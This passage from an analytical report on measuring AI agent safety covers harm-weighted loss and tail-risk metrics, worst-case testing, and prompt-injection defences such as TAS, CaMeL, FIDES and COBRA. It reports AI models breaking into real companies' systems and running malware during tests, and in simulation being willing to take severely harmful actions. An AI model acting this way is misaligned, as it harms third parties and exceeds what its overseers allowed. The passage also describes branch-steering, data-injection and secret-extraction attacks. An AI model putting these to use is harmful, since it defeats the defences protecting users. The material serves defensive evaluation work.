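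Anthropic is right about methods that count failures, and Butler and Finelli's arithmetic shows why. Methods that use token probabilities can estimate rarer failures because they gain information before any failure occurs. But researchers have checked them only at failure rates that could also be measured directly. Jones and colleagues forecast at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, whereas a popular AI model may receive billions a day. Butler and Finelli warned that a statistical model that fits well at moderate failure rates may be wrong at much lower ones, and that no practical test would reveal the error.

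Monitoring an agent in use provides a larger sample than any test. Anthropic's monitoring of its internal use found Fable 5.1 working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. At that rate, a test of 1,000 similar tasks would turn up no cases at least 90% of the time. But monitoring finds such behaviour only after it has happened, and only if the monitor recognises it.

A low failure rate in ordinary use also gives little protection against an attacker if failures are rare only because the situations that trigger them are rare. Suppose one genuine email in a million recreates one of agent B's weak scenarios. B would fail about once in 3.3 million emails, too rarely for almost any test of ordinary use to detect. An attacker who knows how to write such an email would still succeed 30% of the time.

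## When some unsafe actions do far more harm than others

An average unsafe-action rate counts every unsafe action equally, whether the agent deletes a draft or empties a bank account. Suppose one agent deletes ten drafts in 1,000 runs and another empties five bank accounts in the same number of runs. Their rates are 1% and 0.5%, so a reader who sees only the rates could conclude that the second agent is twice as safe, even though it did far more harm.

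### Adding harm to the two email agents

Suppose a failure costs the company $50,000 in each of agent B's two weak scenarios and $100 in each of the other 98. The expected loss is the average loss per attempt, with attempts that do no harm counted as zero. If every scenario is equally likely, it is

$$\text{A: } 1\% \times \frac{98 \times \$100 + 2 \times \$50{,}000}{100} \approx \$11, \qquad \text{B: } 30\% \times \frac{2 \times \$50{,}000}{100} = \$300.$$

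B fails 40% less often than A, but its failures cost the company 27 times as much in total. The average failure costs $50,000 for B and about $1,100 for A, because most of A's failures are cheap.

Until now, B was safer against an attacker who picks scenarios blindly, and A was safer against one who knows where B is weak. With these harms, A is safer against both. An attacker who aims for the costliest scenario causes an expected loss of $500 per attempt against A and $15,000 against B.

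Weighting by harm can also favor an agent whose failures are concentrated. If the two $50,000 scenarios were among those where B never fails, A's expected loss would still be about $11, but B's would be 60 cents.

### The worst few percent

A certain loss of $300 and a 0.6% chance of losing $50,000 have the same expected loss. A large company might consider them equally bad, but a small one might not survive losing $50,000. Two measures used in finance describe the bad outcomes directly. The 95% value at risk is the smallest amount that losses stay within at least 95% of the time. The 95% conditional value at risk is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

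Take a company that recorded these losses over 100 months:

| Loss in the month | Number of months |
|---|---|
| $0 | 80 |
| $1,000 | 12 |
| $20,000 | 7 |
| $500,000 | 1 |

The losses add up to $652,000, so the average is $6,520 a month. Losses were at most $1,000 in 92 months and at most $20,000 in 99, so the 95% value at risk is $20,000. The worst five months are the $500,000 month and four of the $20,000 months, so the conditional value at risk is $580,000 / 5, or $116,000.

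If the worst month had cost $5 million instead, the value at risk would still be $20,000, because it doesn't depend on the size of losses beyond the threshold. The conditional value at risk would rise to about $1 million.

The next table applies the measures to the two email agents. It assumes 100 independent attempts a month, each in a randomly chosen scenario.

| Per month | Agent A | Agent B |
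|---|---|---|
| Average number of unsafe actions | 1 | 0.6 |
| Expected loss | $1,098 | $30,000 |
| 95% value at risk | $300 | $100,000 |
| 95% conditional value at risk | about $20,000 | about $126,000 |

A does better on every measure except the number of unsafe actions. But its 95% value at risk understates how much harm it can do. A causes a $50,000 loss in about 2% of months, and the measure leaves out the worst 5% of months.

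### Why average losses settle slowly

An expected loss is harder to measure than a failure rate. Suppose a tester runs agent A 1,000 times, ten times in each scenario, and averages the losses. There is an 82% chance that A never fails in either of the expensive scenarios, in which case the measured loss will average about $1 per run. If A does fail in either one, the average will be at least $50. A test of this length is therefore unlikely to give a result close to the true figure of $11.

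The tester can get a better estimate by running the most harmful scenarios more often and correcting for this afterwards, as in the methods for estimating rare failure rates. This works if the tester knows which failures are most harmful and roughly how much harm they do, but with real breaches the amount of harm is often the most uncertain part of the estimate.

Breach losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large losses are rare but common enough to make up much of the total. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) found a median of $603,000 and a mean of $14 million among publicly reported losses from security incidents between 2015 and 2024. The cheaper half of the incidents therefore made up at most about 2% of the total. In a NetDiligence study of insurance claims described by Carrier Management (2025), the smallest claims were under $1,000 and the largest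 over $500 million. Only eight of roughly 9,200 claims exceeded $100 million. A random sample of 100 claims would have about an 8% chance of including at least one of those eight, which would add at least $1 million to the sample's average.

Researchers often describe such losses with a power law, in which the chance of a loss larger than $x$ is roughly proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) cites studies that estimate $\alpha$ for cyber losses at between 0.6 and 0.7. At 0.7, losses ten times as large are only about five times as rare. Losses between $10 million and $100 million therefore add about twice as much to the average as those between $1 million and $10 million, and losses between $100 million and $1 billion add about four times as much. The average keeps growing as the sample includes larger losses, and in the model it is infinite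 whenever $\alpha$ is 1 or less.

Real losses cannot be infinite, because there is only so much money in the world. Chen and Wang still defend models with an infinite average loss because they often fit the data better, and they warn that standard methods based on averages can fail when the tail is this heavy.

The evidence for a power law is not conclusive. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, studied more than 150 events that each led to insurance claims from several organisations. Events with ten times as many victims were about 5.5 times as rare. But a lognormal distribution, which has a finite average and makes extreme events rarer, fitted the data about as well as a power law. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) found that a lognormal and a power law with an upper limit fitted the sizes of hacking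 breaches equally well.

The choice of curve matters most for events larger than any in the data. Using the power law, Henderson and colleagues estimate that an event 100 times the size of the largest in their data should happen about once in 206 years. When they repeated the calculation on resampled data, the standard deviation of this estimate was 621 years.

Heavy tails also make the conditional value at risk hard to estimate, because it depends on the few largest losses. If the average loss is infinite in a model, so is the conditional value at risk. The value at risk stays finite and needs less data, but it leaves out the largest losses. Even this measure can be unreliable. When the Cyentia Institute tracked losses over time, it had to use the 90th percentile because it sometimes had too little data to estimate the 95th.

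### A limit on the worst steps

The same idea can also restrict an agent while it works. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, describe a safeguard called TAS that gives each task a budget of 20 risk points. Before the agent takes a step, TAS does the following:

1. It samples 200 possible outputs for the proposed action and gives each a cost in points.
2. It averages the costliest 5%, with slightly more weight on the highest. With equal weights, this would be the conditional value at risk.
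3. It compares the result with the points left in the budget. If the step fits, the agent may proceed, and the cost of the step comes off the budget.
4. If the step does not fit, the agent must try a different action. After several failed tries, TAS ends the task with a safe reply.

Because all steps share one budget, a risky early step leaves less of it for later steps. Checking each step separately could approve a series of moderately risky steps that are dangerous together.

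TAS scores each action partly by fixed rules. It sorts the action into one of four risk levels, worth 0.5, 2, 6 or 12 points, based on clues such as words like "transfer" or "delete" in the tool's name. It then multiplies the points by 0.8 if the action only reads data, by 1.8 if it sends something over a network, or by 2.2 if it is irreversible. Outside recipients and personal data raise the score further. Under these rules, a harmless read gets 0.4 points, while a critical action that sends data outside the company gets at least 39, more than the entire budget. TAS combines the result with a risk score from an AI model.

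The rule-based cost does not depend on how much money is at stake, so it can be the same for a $5 transfer and a $50,000 transfer to the same person. The AI model receives the details of the action and may correct for this.

Pan and colleagues tested TAS with four large models on a public benchmark. The table shows the average attack success rates, including those for a version that limited the average cost of all 200 outputs instead of the worst 5%.

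| Where the attacker's instruction was | No defence | Limit on the average | TAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the user's message | 76.9% | 78.9% | 45.2% |
| In outside material | 48.6% | 46.8% | 29.7% |

Limiting the average gave almost no protection. This supports the argument for looking at the worst cases, but the comparison may be unfair. The overall average is never higher than the average of the worst 5%, so a budget of 20 is looser when it applies to the overall average. A smaller budget for the overall average might have worked better.

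It is harder to explain why removing the extra weight on the highest costs raised GPT-4o's attack success rate from 40% to 68% for attacks in the user's message. With the published settings, the largest weight is only about 5% greater than the smallest, so removing the extra weight should have made little difference.

The attack success rates also count every successful attack equally, so they cannot show whether TAS prevented the most harmful ones. Pan and colleagues found fewer high-cost steps with TAS, but they measured cost with the same scorer that TAS uses to block steps. An independent estimate of the damage in dollars would be stronger evidence. An attacker who knew the rules might look for harmful actions that score low, such as using a powerful tool with an innocent name.

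### Six runs out of 141,006

In 2026, several developers discovered that their models had entered real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. After OpenAI disclosed such a case in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems in a total of six runs, or about 0.004% of those reviewed.

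Most tests of agents would measure such a rate as zero. Yet in one incident Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data, and in another its malicious software ran on 15 outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from runs that its first review had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from other kinds of work, and found no other cases as serious. The seven runs now known make up about one in 69 million of this larger set. That rate is about 3,000 times lower than in July, although the known damage has grown.

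The low rate is also a poor guide to what the models do when the same situation recurs. In Anthropic's simulation of one incident, Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models were willing to do so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to the real world, but the results suggest that the incidents were rare mainly because the situation was rare, as with agent B's weak scenarios.

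Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports a configuration error at Meta similar to Anthropic's, and Willison (2026) notes that Google confirmed Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also discusses a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions.

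Even these few incidents are hard to rank by seriousness. In July, Anthropic considered the database incident the most serious in its impact. In September, it was most concerned about the malicious software, because of how the model had dismissed evidence that the systems were real. A company estimating its losses would give more weight to the database incident, while a developer deciding what to fix might give more to the malicious software.

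### Are harm scores just guesses?

Weighting unsafe actions by harm is difficult because someone has to estimate the harm. The average loss over the 141,006 runs would be 43 cents if each of Anthropic's six runs did $10,000 of damage, and $43 if each did $1 million. A tester who can choose between such estimates can make an agent's average loss look small or large.

An unweighted rate also relies on a guess about harm, because it treats every failure as equally harmful, and that guess is often worse than an explicit estimate. According to the Cyentia Institute, the median loss in 2008 was about $150,000 for accidental disclosures and insider misuse, and about $156,000 for ransomware, so counting these incidents equally would have been reasonable. By 2024 the medians were $6,900 and $3.2 million, and equal weights would have been wrong by a factor of more than 450.

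A rough estimate of harm can be enough to choose between two agents. B has a higher expected loss than A as long as a failure in its weak scenarios costs more than about $170. The company's estimate of $50,000 could be almost 300 times too high, and A would still be the better choice. But B's expected loss of $300 per attempt would then be too high by the same factor, so the company should not use it to decide how much insurance to buy.

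Point scores like those in TAS need more caution than dollar estimates because changing the points assigned to each level can reverse a ranking, as it can with averaged security ratings. One critical action counts as much as 24 low-risk ones under TAS's values of 0.5, 2, 6 and 12, but it would count as much as only four if the levels were worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points.

Equal weights have the advantage that a tester cannot adjust them after seeing the results. Testers who use harm scores can get the same protection by publishing the scores before the test. They should also report a separate count for each kind of failure, because the same failure can cost one customer far more than another. In the Cyentia data, the 95th-percentile loss was $9.1 million for companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue and $266 million for those with more than $10 billion. Each customer can then apply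 their own costs to the counts and check whether the ranking changes.

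## What worst-case tests and guarantees can show

If an attack on agent B can cost the company $50,000, its managers may care less about averages than about the worst an attacker could do. But "worst case" can refer to three different things:

- The **worst result found** is the highest success rate among the attacks that a tester tried.
- The **worst possible result** is the highest success rate among all the attacks that the threat model allows.
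- A **guarantee by design** is a limit that the software enforces whichever attack arrives.

Let $p(a)$ be the chance that attack $a$ succeeds, $T$ the set of attacks the tester tried, $A$ the set the threat model allows, and $b$ the guaranteed limit. Then

$$\max_{a\in T} p(a)\;\le\;\max_{a\in A} p(a)\;\le\; b.$$

B's worst possible result over the tester's 100 scenarios is 30%. A tester who searched a random 50 of them would have a 25% chance of missing both weak ones. In that case, the worst result found would be 0% for B and 1% for agent A, so B would look safer. If the company's mail server blocked B's messages to outsiders, the guaranteed limit on leaks by email would be 0%, even if injections fooled B every time.

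### When a search finds nothing

An untried attack may work better than any tried so far, so the worst result found is only a lower limit on the worst possible result. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) faced this problem when testing their own defence, which trains models to respond to material containing an injection as they would have responded without it. The defence cut the success rate of AgentDojo's static attacks against Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, from 39.5% to 1.0%. The team then tried PISmith, a program that improves its injections by trial and error against a particular model. Against most combinations of model and defence, no attempt earned any reward, so the program had no signal showing which attempts were more promising.

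The team claimed robustness only against static attacks, although they could have presented this result as a perfect score. They wrote that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness."

A search that finds no weakness is some evidence that the agent has none, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often the search finds a weakness that exists. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent has a serious weakness. If the search would find such a weakness 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to 17%. If it would find one only 5% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to 49%. Testers can estimate this detection rate by running the same search on agents with known weaknesses.

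Attack searches can differ a lot in how many successes they find on the same target. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* reports that Prompt Siren, a publicly available attack program, had two successes on the 80 AgentDojo scenarios where the Google DeepMind researchers' own attackers had six. Giving Prompt Siren more turns did not seem to help. Gemini 4 Argon was the researchers' best attacker, partly because it was good at making the injected step look like something the user's task required.

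The worst observed rate can also be too high by chance. Agent A's true rate is 1% in every scenario, but if a tester runs each of 100 scenarios ten times, agent A will fail at least once in about ten of them, and its worst observed rate will be 10% or more. The tester can correct this by rerunning the worst scenarios and using only the new results.

### Nine defences under 20,000 attacks

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing. They attacked a chatbot built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose standing instructions contained three secrets, such as a login token. In each round, an AI attacker sent ten messages, scored the replies by how much they revealed, and developed the best messages further. Each secret was worth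 0.3 points, the bot's name 0.1 and a copied phrase 0.05. A score of 0.9 counted as a critical leak.

| Defence | Rounds until a critical leak |
|---|---|
| Screening of incoming messages | 39 |
| Rules against revealing secrets | 49 |
| Tags that mark the user's text as data | 84 |
| Priority for the developer's instructions | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the other instructions | 277 |
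| Output filter, alone or with all the other defences | None in 500 |

A short test would have been misleading. With security rules before and after the other instructions, the worst score was 0.05 after 25 rounds but 0.95 by round 277. Scores typically stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped in a single round.

Each defence that relied on the model to protect itself broke when used alone. Screening also broke, because the attacker kept finding wordings it missed. Combining all the defences except the output filter worked better. With that combination, 23 of 5,000 attacks revealed something, but the worst score was 0.1, too low for even one complete secret to have leaked.

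The output filter is ordinary program code that blocks any reply containing text from the standing instructions. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks with the filter on. (They also describe six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would make 30,000.)

This zero covers only exact copies, because the scoring program counted only those as leaks and the filter had already blocked almost all of them. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that a reply spelling out the login token letter by letter could have passed the filter and still scored zero. The attacker also had little chance of finding this trick, because it learned mainly from its highest-scoring messages and every message scored zero. They tested the filter with only one model and with single messages, not conversations.

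However, a programmer can confirm by reading the code, without running 15,000 attacks, that the filter blocks any reply containing an exact copy of the secret. The group also recommends a stronger measure: keeping secrets out of the model's instructions altogether, so that it has none to reveal.

### Planning before reading

Agents need guarantees about actions as well as text. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, provides a guarantee about actions by separating the user's trusted instructions from the untrusted data an agent reads. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes how two models do this. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which cannot use tools, reads the untrusted material and returns values for the program to use.

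Suppose a user asks the agent to pay the invoice in a supplier's latest email. The program finds the email, has the second model extract the account number and amount, and makes the payment. If the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the program doesn't forward it, because it has no step for doing so. Foerster and colleagues call this control-flow integrity, meaning that the planner alone decides which steps the program can take, in what order and under what conditions.

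The guarantee does not cover the values the program uses. An injection could make the second model return the attacker's account number, and the program would then pay the attacker. For this reason, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that separating instructions from data is unlikely to be enough. CaMeL also tracks where values come from, so a policy can block actions such as a payment to an account number taken from an email.

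Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, tested CaMeL with 108 attacks that falsify data instead of giving orders. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time with no added defence and 25.0% when CaMeL only separated the two models. Adding its normal policies lowered this to 23.1%, a difference of two attacks. The researchers found a bug that made the software lose track of a value's origin when the second model extracted it. CaMeL's strict mode, which also tracks indirect influence, stopped all 108 attacks, but the agent then completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without CaMeL.

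The bug was in the software rather than the design, so even a guarantee by design needs testing with suitable attacks. Choi and colleagues also ran 935 ordinary injections, which would not have revealed the bug on their own. These succeeded 0.2% of the time with no added defence and at most 0.7% of the time with any defence.

### Labels on data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that bases its guarantee on labels. Each piece of data has a label showing whether its source is trusted and who may read it. When the agent combines data, the restrictions on each piece apply to the result. A summary of a trusted report and an untrusted web page is therefore untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan another, only Bob and Carol may read a text that draws on both.

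Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy. One possible rule allows an action with serious consequences only if untrusted data did not influence it. Another allows the agent to send information only to people permitted to read it.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of three emails, to be sent to a colleague:

1. The planning model asks for the emails. The software stores their text and shows the planner only a name for it, such as "emails-1".
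2. A separate model without tools summarises the text, and the software stores the summary under another name.
3. The planner tells the software to send the stored summary to the colleague.

An injection in one of the emails can spoil the summary but cannot change who receives it, because the planner never reads the emails or the summary. When the planner needs to learn something from an email, such as whether anyone has asked for a meeting, FIDES can restrict the answer to yes or no. An attacker may be able to cause a false "yes", but a one-word answer cannot contain an instruction to send money.

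Costa and colleagues show that this kind of tracking can enforce a property known as explicit secrecy. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be two versions of the agent's data that differ only in their secrets, and let $g$ be the combined effect of the steps the agent took. Then

$$d_1 =_L d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_L g(d_2),$$

where $=_L$ means that the public parts are identical. In other words, the steps copy no secret into public data. But an observer may still learn a secret from *which* steps the agent takes. If a user says "Book a specialist if my test is positive", the booking reveals the result. The property also leaves out clues from timing and message length.

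The guarantee assumes that the labels are correct and that nobody has tampered with the user's messages or the tool descriptions. Labels can easily be wrong. For example, FIDES uses an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, but those people may have shared it more widely.

In tests on AgentDojo, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent without policies. With policies on, Costa and colleagues count no successful injections against any of their agents. The benchmark's own scoring reported three against FIDES, but they rejected these after inspecting them by hand. Across all their agents, the rejected cases included actions that the policies allowed, such as certain Slack messages without links. A customer might still object to such a message, so how much the zero count shows about safety depends on which actions the policies forbid.

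Policies also prevent agents from completing some legitimate tasks. The table gives the share of tasks completed without any attack, using GPT-4o.

| Kind of task | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

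A better model can recover some of the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. But many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is what the policy is meant to prevent. However good the model is, it can complete those tasks only if the company decides to trust the file.

### Agents that use a screen

Planning in advance is harder for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, because the planner cannot reliably predict what will appear there. Foerster and colleagues had the planner write programs with branches for the events it could predict, such as a cookie notice. These programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with four for AgentDojo tasks. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

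Branches give attackers a new opportunity. An advertisement disguised as a cookie notice can send the program down the branch for real cookie notices, where the agent clicks the ad and takes the user to the attacker's site. The control-flow guarantee still holds, because the attacker has not added a step.

In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) built 101 tasks to test branch steering and related attacks. The attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against a standard agent and 89.5% against one with a separate planner, so separation alone gave little protection. The team's own system, COBRA, also limits in advance which websites each branch may contact. If the user has approved a description of a site, COBRA can also limit what the agent does there. It blocked every attack and kept 97% of the ordinary performance of the agent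 with a separate planner.

The scoring partly explains this zero. An attack counted as successful only if the harmful action broke the limits in force, so limits that were too loose might have gone unnoticed. Attacks from other researchers are a more independent check. Of 1,312 attacks from four published benchmarks, 1,259 fell within COBRA's threat model, and it blocked all of those. Its guarantee does not cover the other 53. COBRA checks only web requests and tool calls, so it would not stop a click that deletes a file on the user's own computer.

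An AI model still writes COBRA's limits. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that such defences can be worthwhile even if a model or a person has to make some of the decisions, because a good design replaces the attacker's raw text with a few narrow choices, which are easier to study and control. For example, it is easier to check whether a model picked the right website for a task than whether it will recognise every deceptive page.

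### Can worst-case measures rank agents?

One objection to worst-case measures is that every agent fails if the threat model allows the attacker enough. Language models pick their words partly at random, so an attacker with unlimited attempts would eventually obtain almost any unsafe action that the surrounding software permits. The worst-case failure rate would then be close to 100% for careful and careless agents alike. Guarantees have the same problem. FIDES, for example, trusts the user's messages, so it gives no protection from someone who steals the user's unlocked laptop and types messages on it.

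A measure that fails every agent cannot rank them or show progress. Deep and colleagues attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without added defences, and each revealed all three secrets. Gemini and GPT-5.4 reached their worst scores within ten rounds, but Claude took 300. Each model attacked itself, so Claude may also have been a weaker attacker. Reporting only that all three "can be broken" would hide how much longer Claude took. It would also ignore how likely an attack is, counting one that takes an expert a month the same as one that anyone can copy from a website.

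These are good objections to a worst case without limits, but the measure becomes informative when the attacker is limited. In the test of nine configurations, none of the five defences that eventually broke had a critical leak within 25 rounds, three had one within 100, and all five had one within 300. Of these limits, only 100 rounds shows a difference between these five defences, which is another reason to publish results at several limits. Choosing limits that match the effort real attackers are likely to make also takes likelihood into account, though only roughly.

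Even with a suitable limit, one search per defence is too few to rank the defences. If all five were equally strong, with the same constant chance of a critical leak in every round, the longest search would still last at least seven times as long as the shortest in about three quarters of experiments. The actual range, 39 to 277 rounds, is about sevenfold, so chance alone could explain it. Chance would produce a narrower range if the attacker improved steadily. Either way, a tester would need to repeat the searches to find out which defence is strongest.

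If an agent's design guarantees that an attack cannot succeed, the company does not have to estimate how likely the attack is or how much criminals will spend on it. It can compare two agents by listing the harmful actions that each design still permits.

### When the worst scenario should decide

The worst scenario for agent A has a failure rate of 1%, and the worst for B has 30%. Suppose a share $q$ of attackers know B's weak scenarios and can create them, while the rest pick scenarios blindly. A first attempt against B then succeeds with probability

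$$30\%\times q + 0.6\%\times(1-q),$$

which is more than A's 1% once $q$ exceeds about 1.4%. If every breach costs the same, one informed attacker in about 74 is enough to make A the better choice. Many attackers could be informed if anyone can open an account and study B in private. In that case the worst scenario should decide.

The worst case should not decide the choice between agents A and B if attackers cannot create it. Suppose both of B's weak scenarios require a message from the company's own payroll system, which outsiders cannot write to. In the scenarios outsiders can create, B never fails and A fails 1% of the time, so B is safer against outsiders. The company would still have to consider dishonest employees.

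The worst scenario also matters less if it would do little harm, for example if even a well-informed attacker could only make B misfile newsletters.

Once the company knows where B is weak, it may be able to remove the danger. Suppose both weak scenarios involve changing a supplier's bank details. The company could set its payment software to reject such changes until an employee has phoned the supplier to confirm them. The employee must take the phone number from the company's own records, because the attacker may have put a false one in the email. An injection might still fool B, but it could not redirect a payment by itself. B would have no known way to cause harm in the 100 scenarios, while A could still cause harm in 98 of them.
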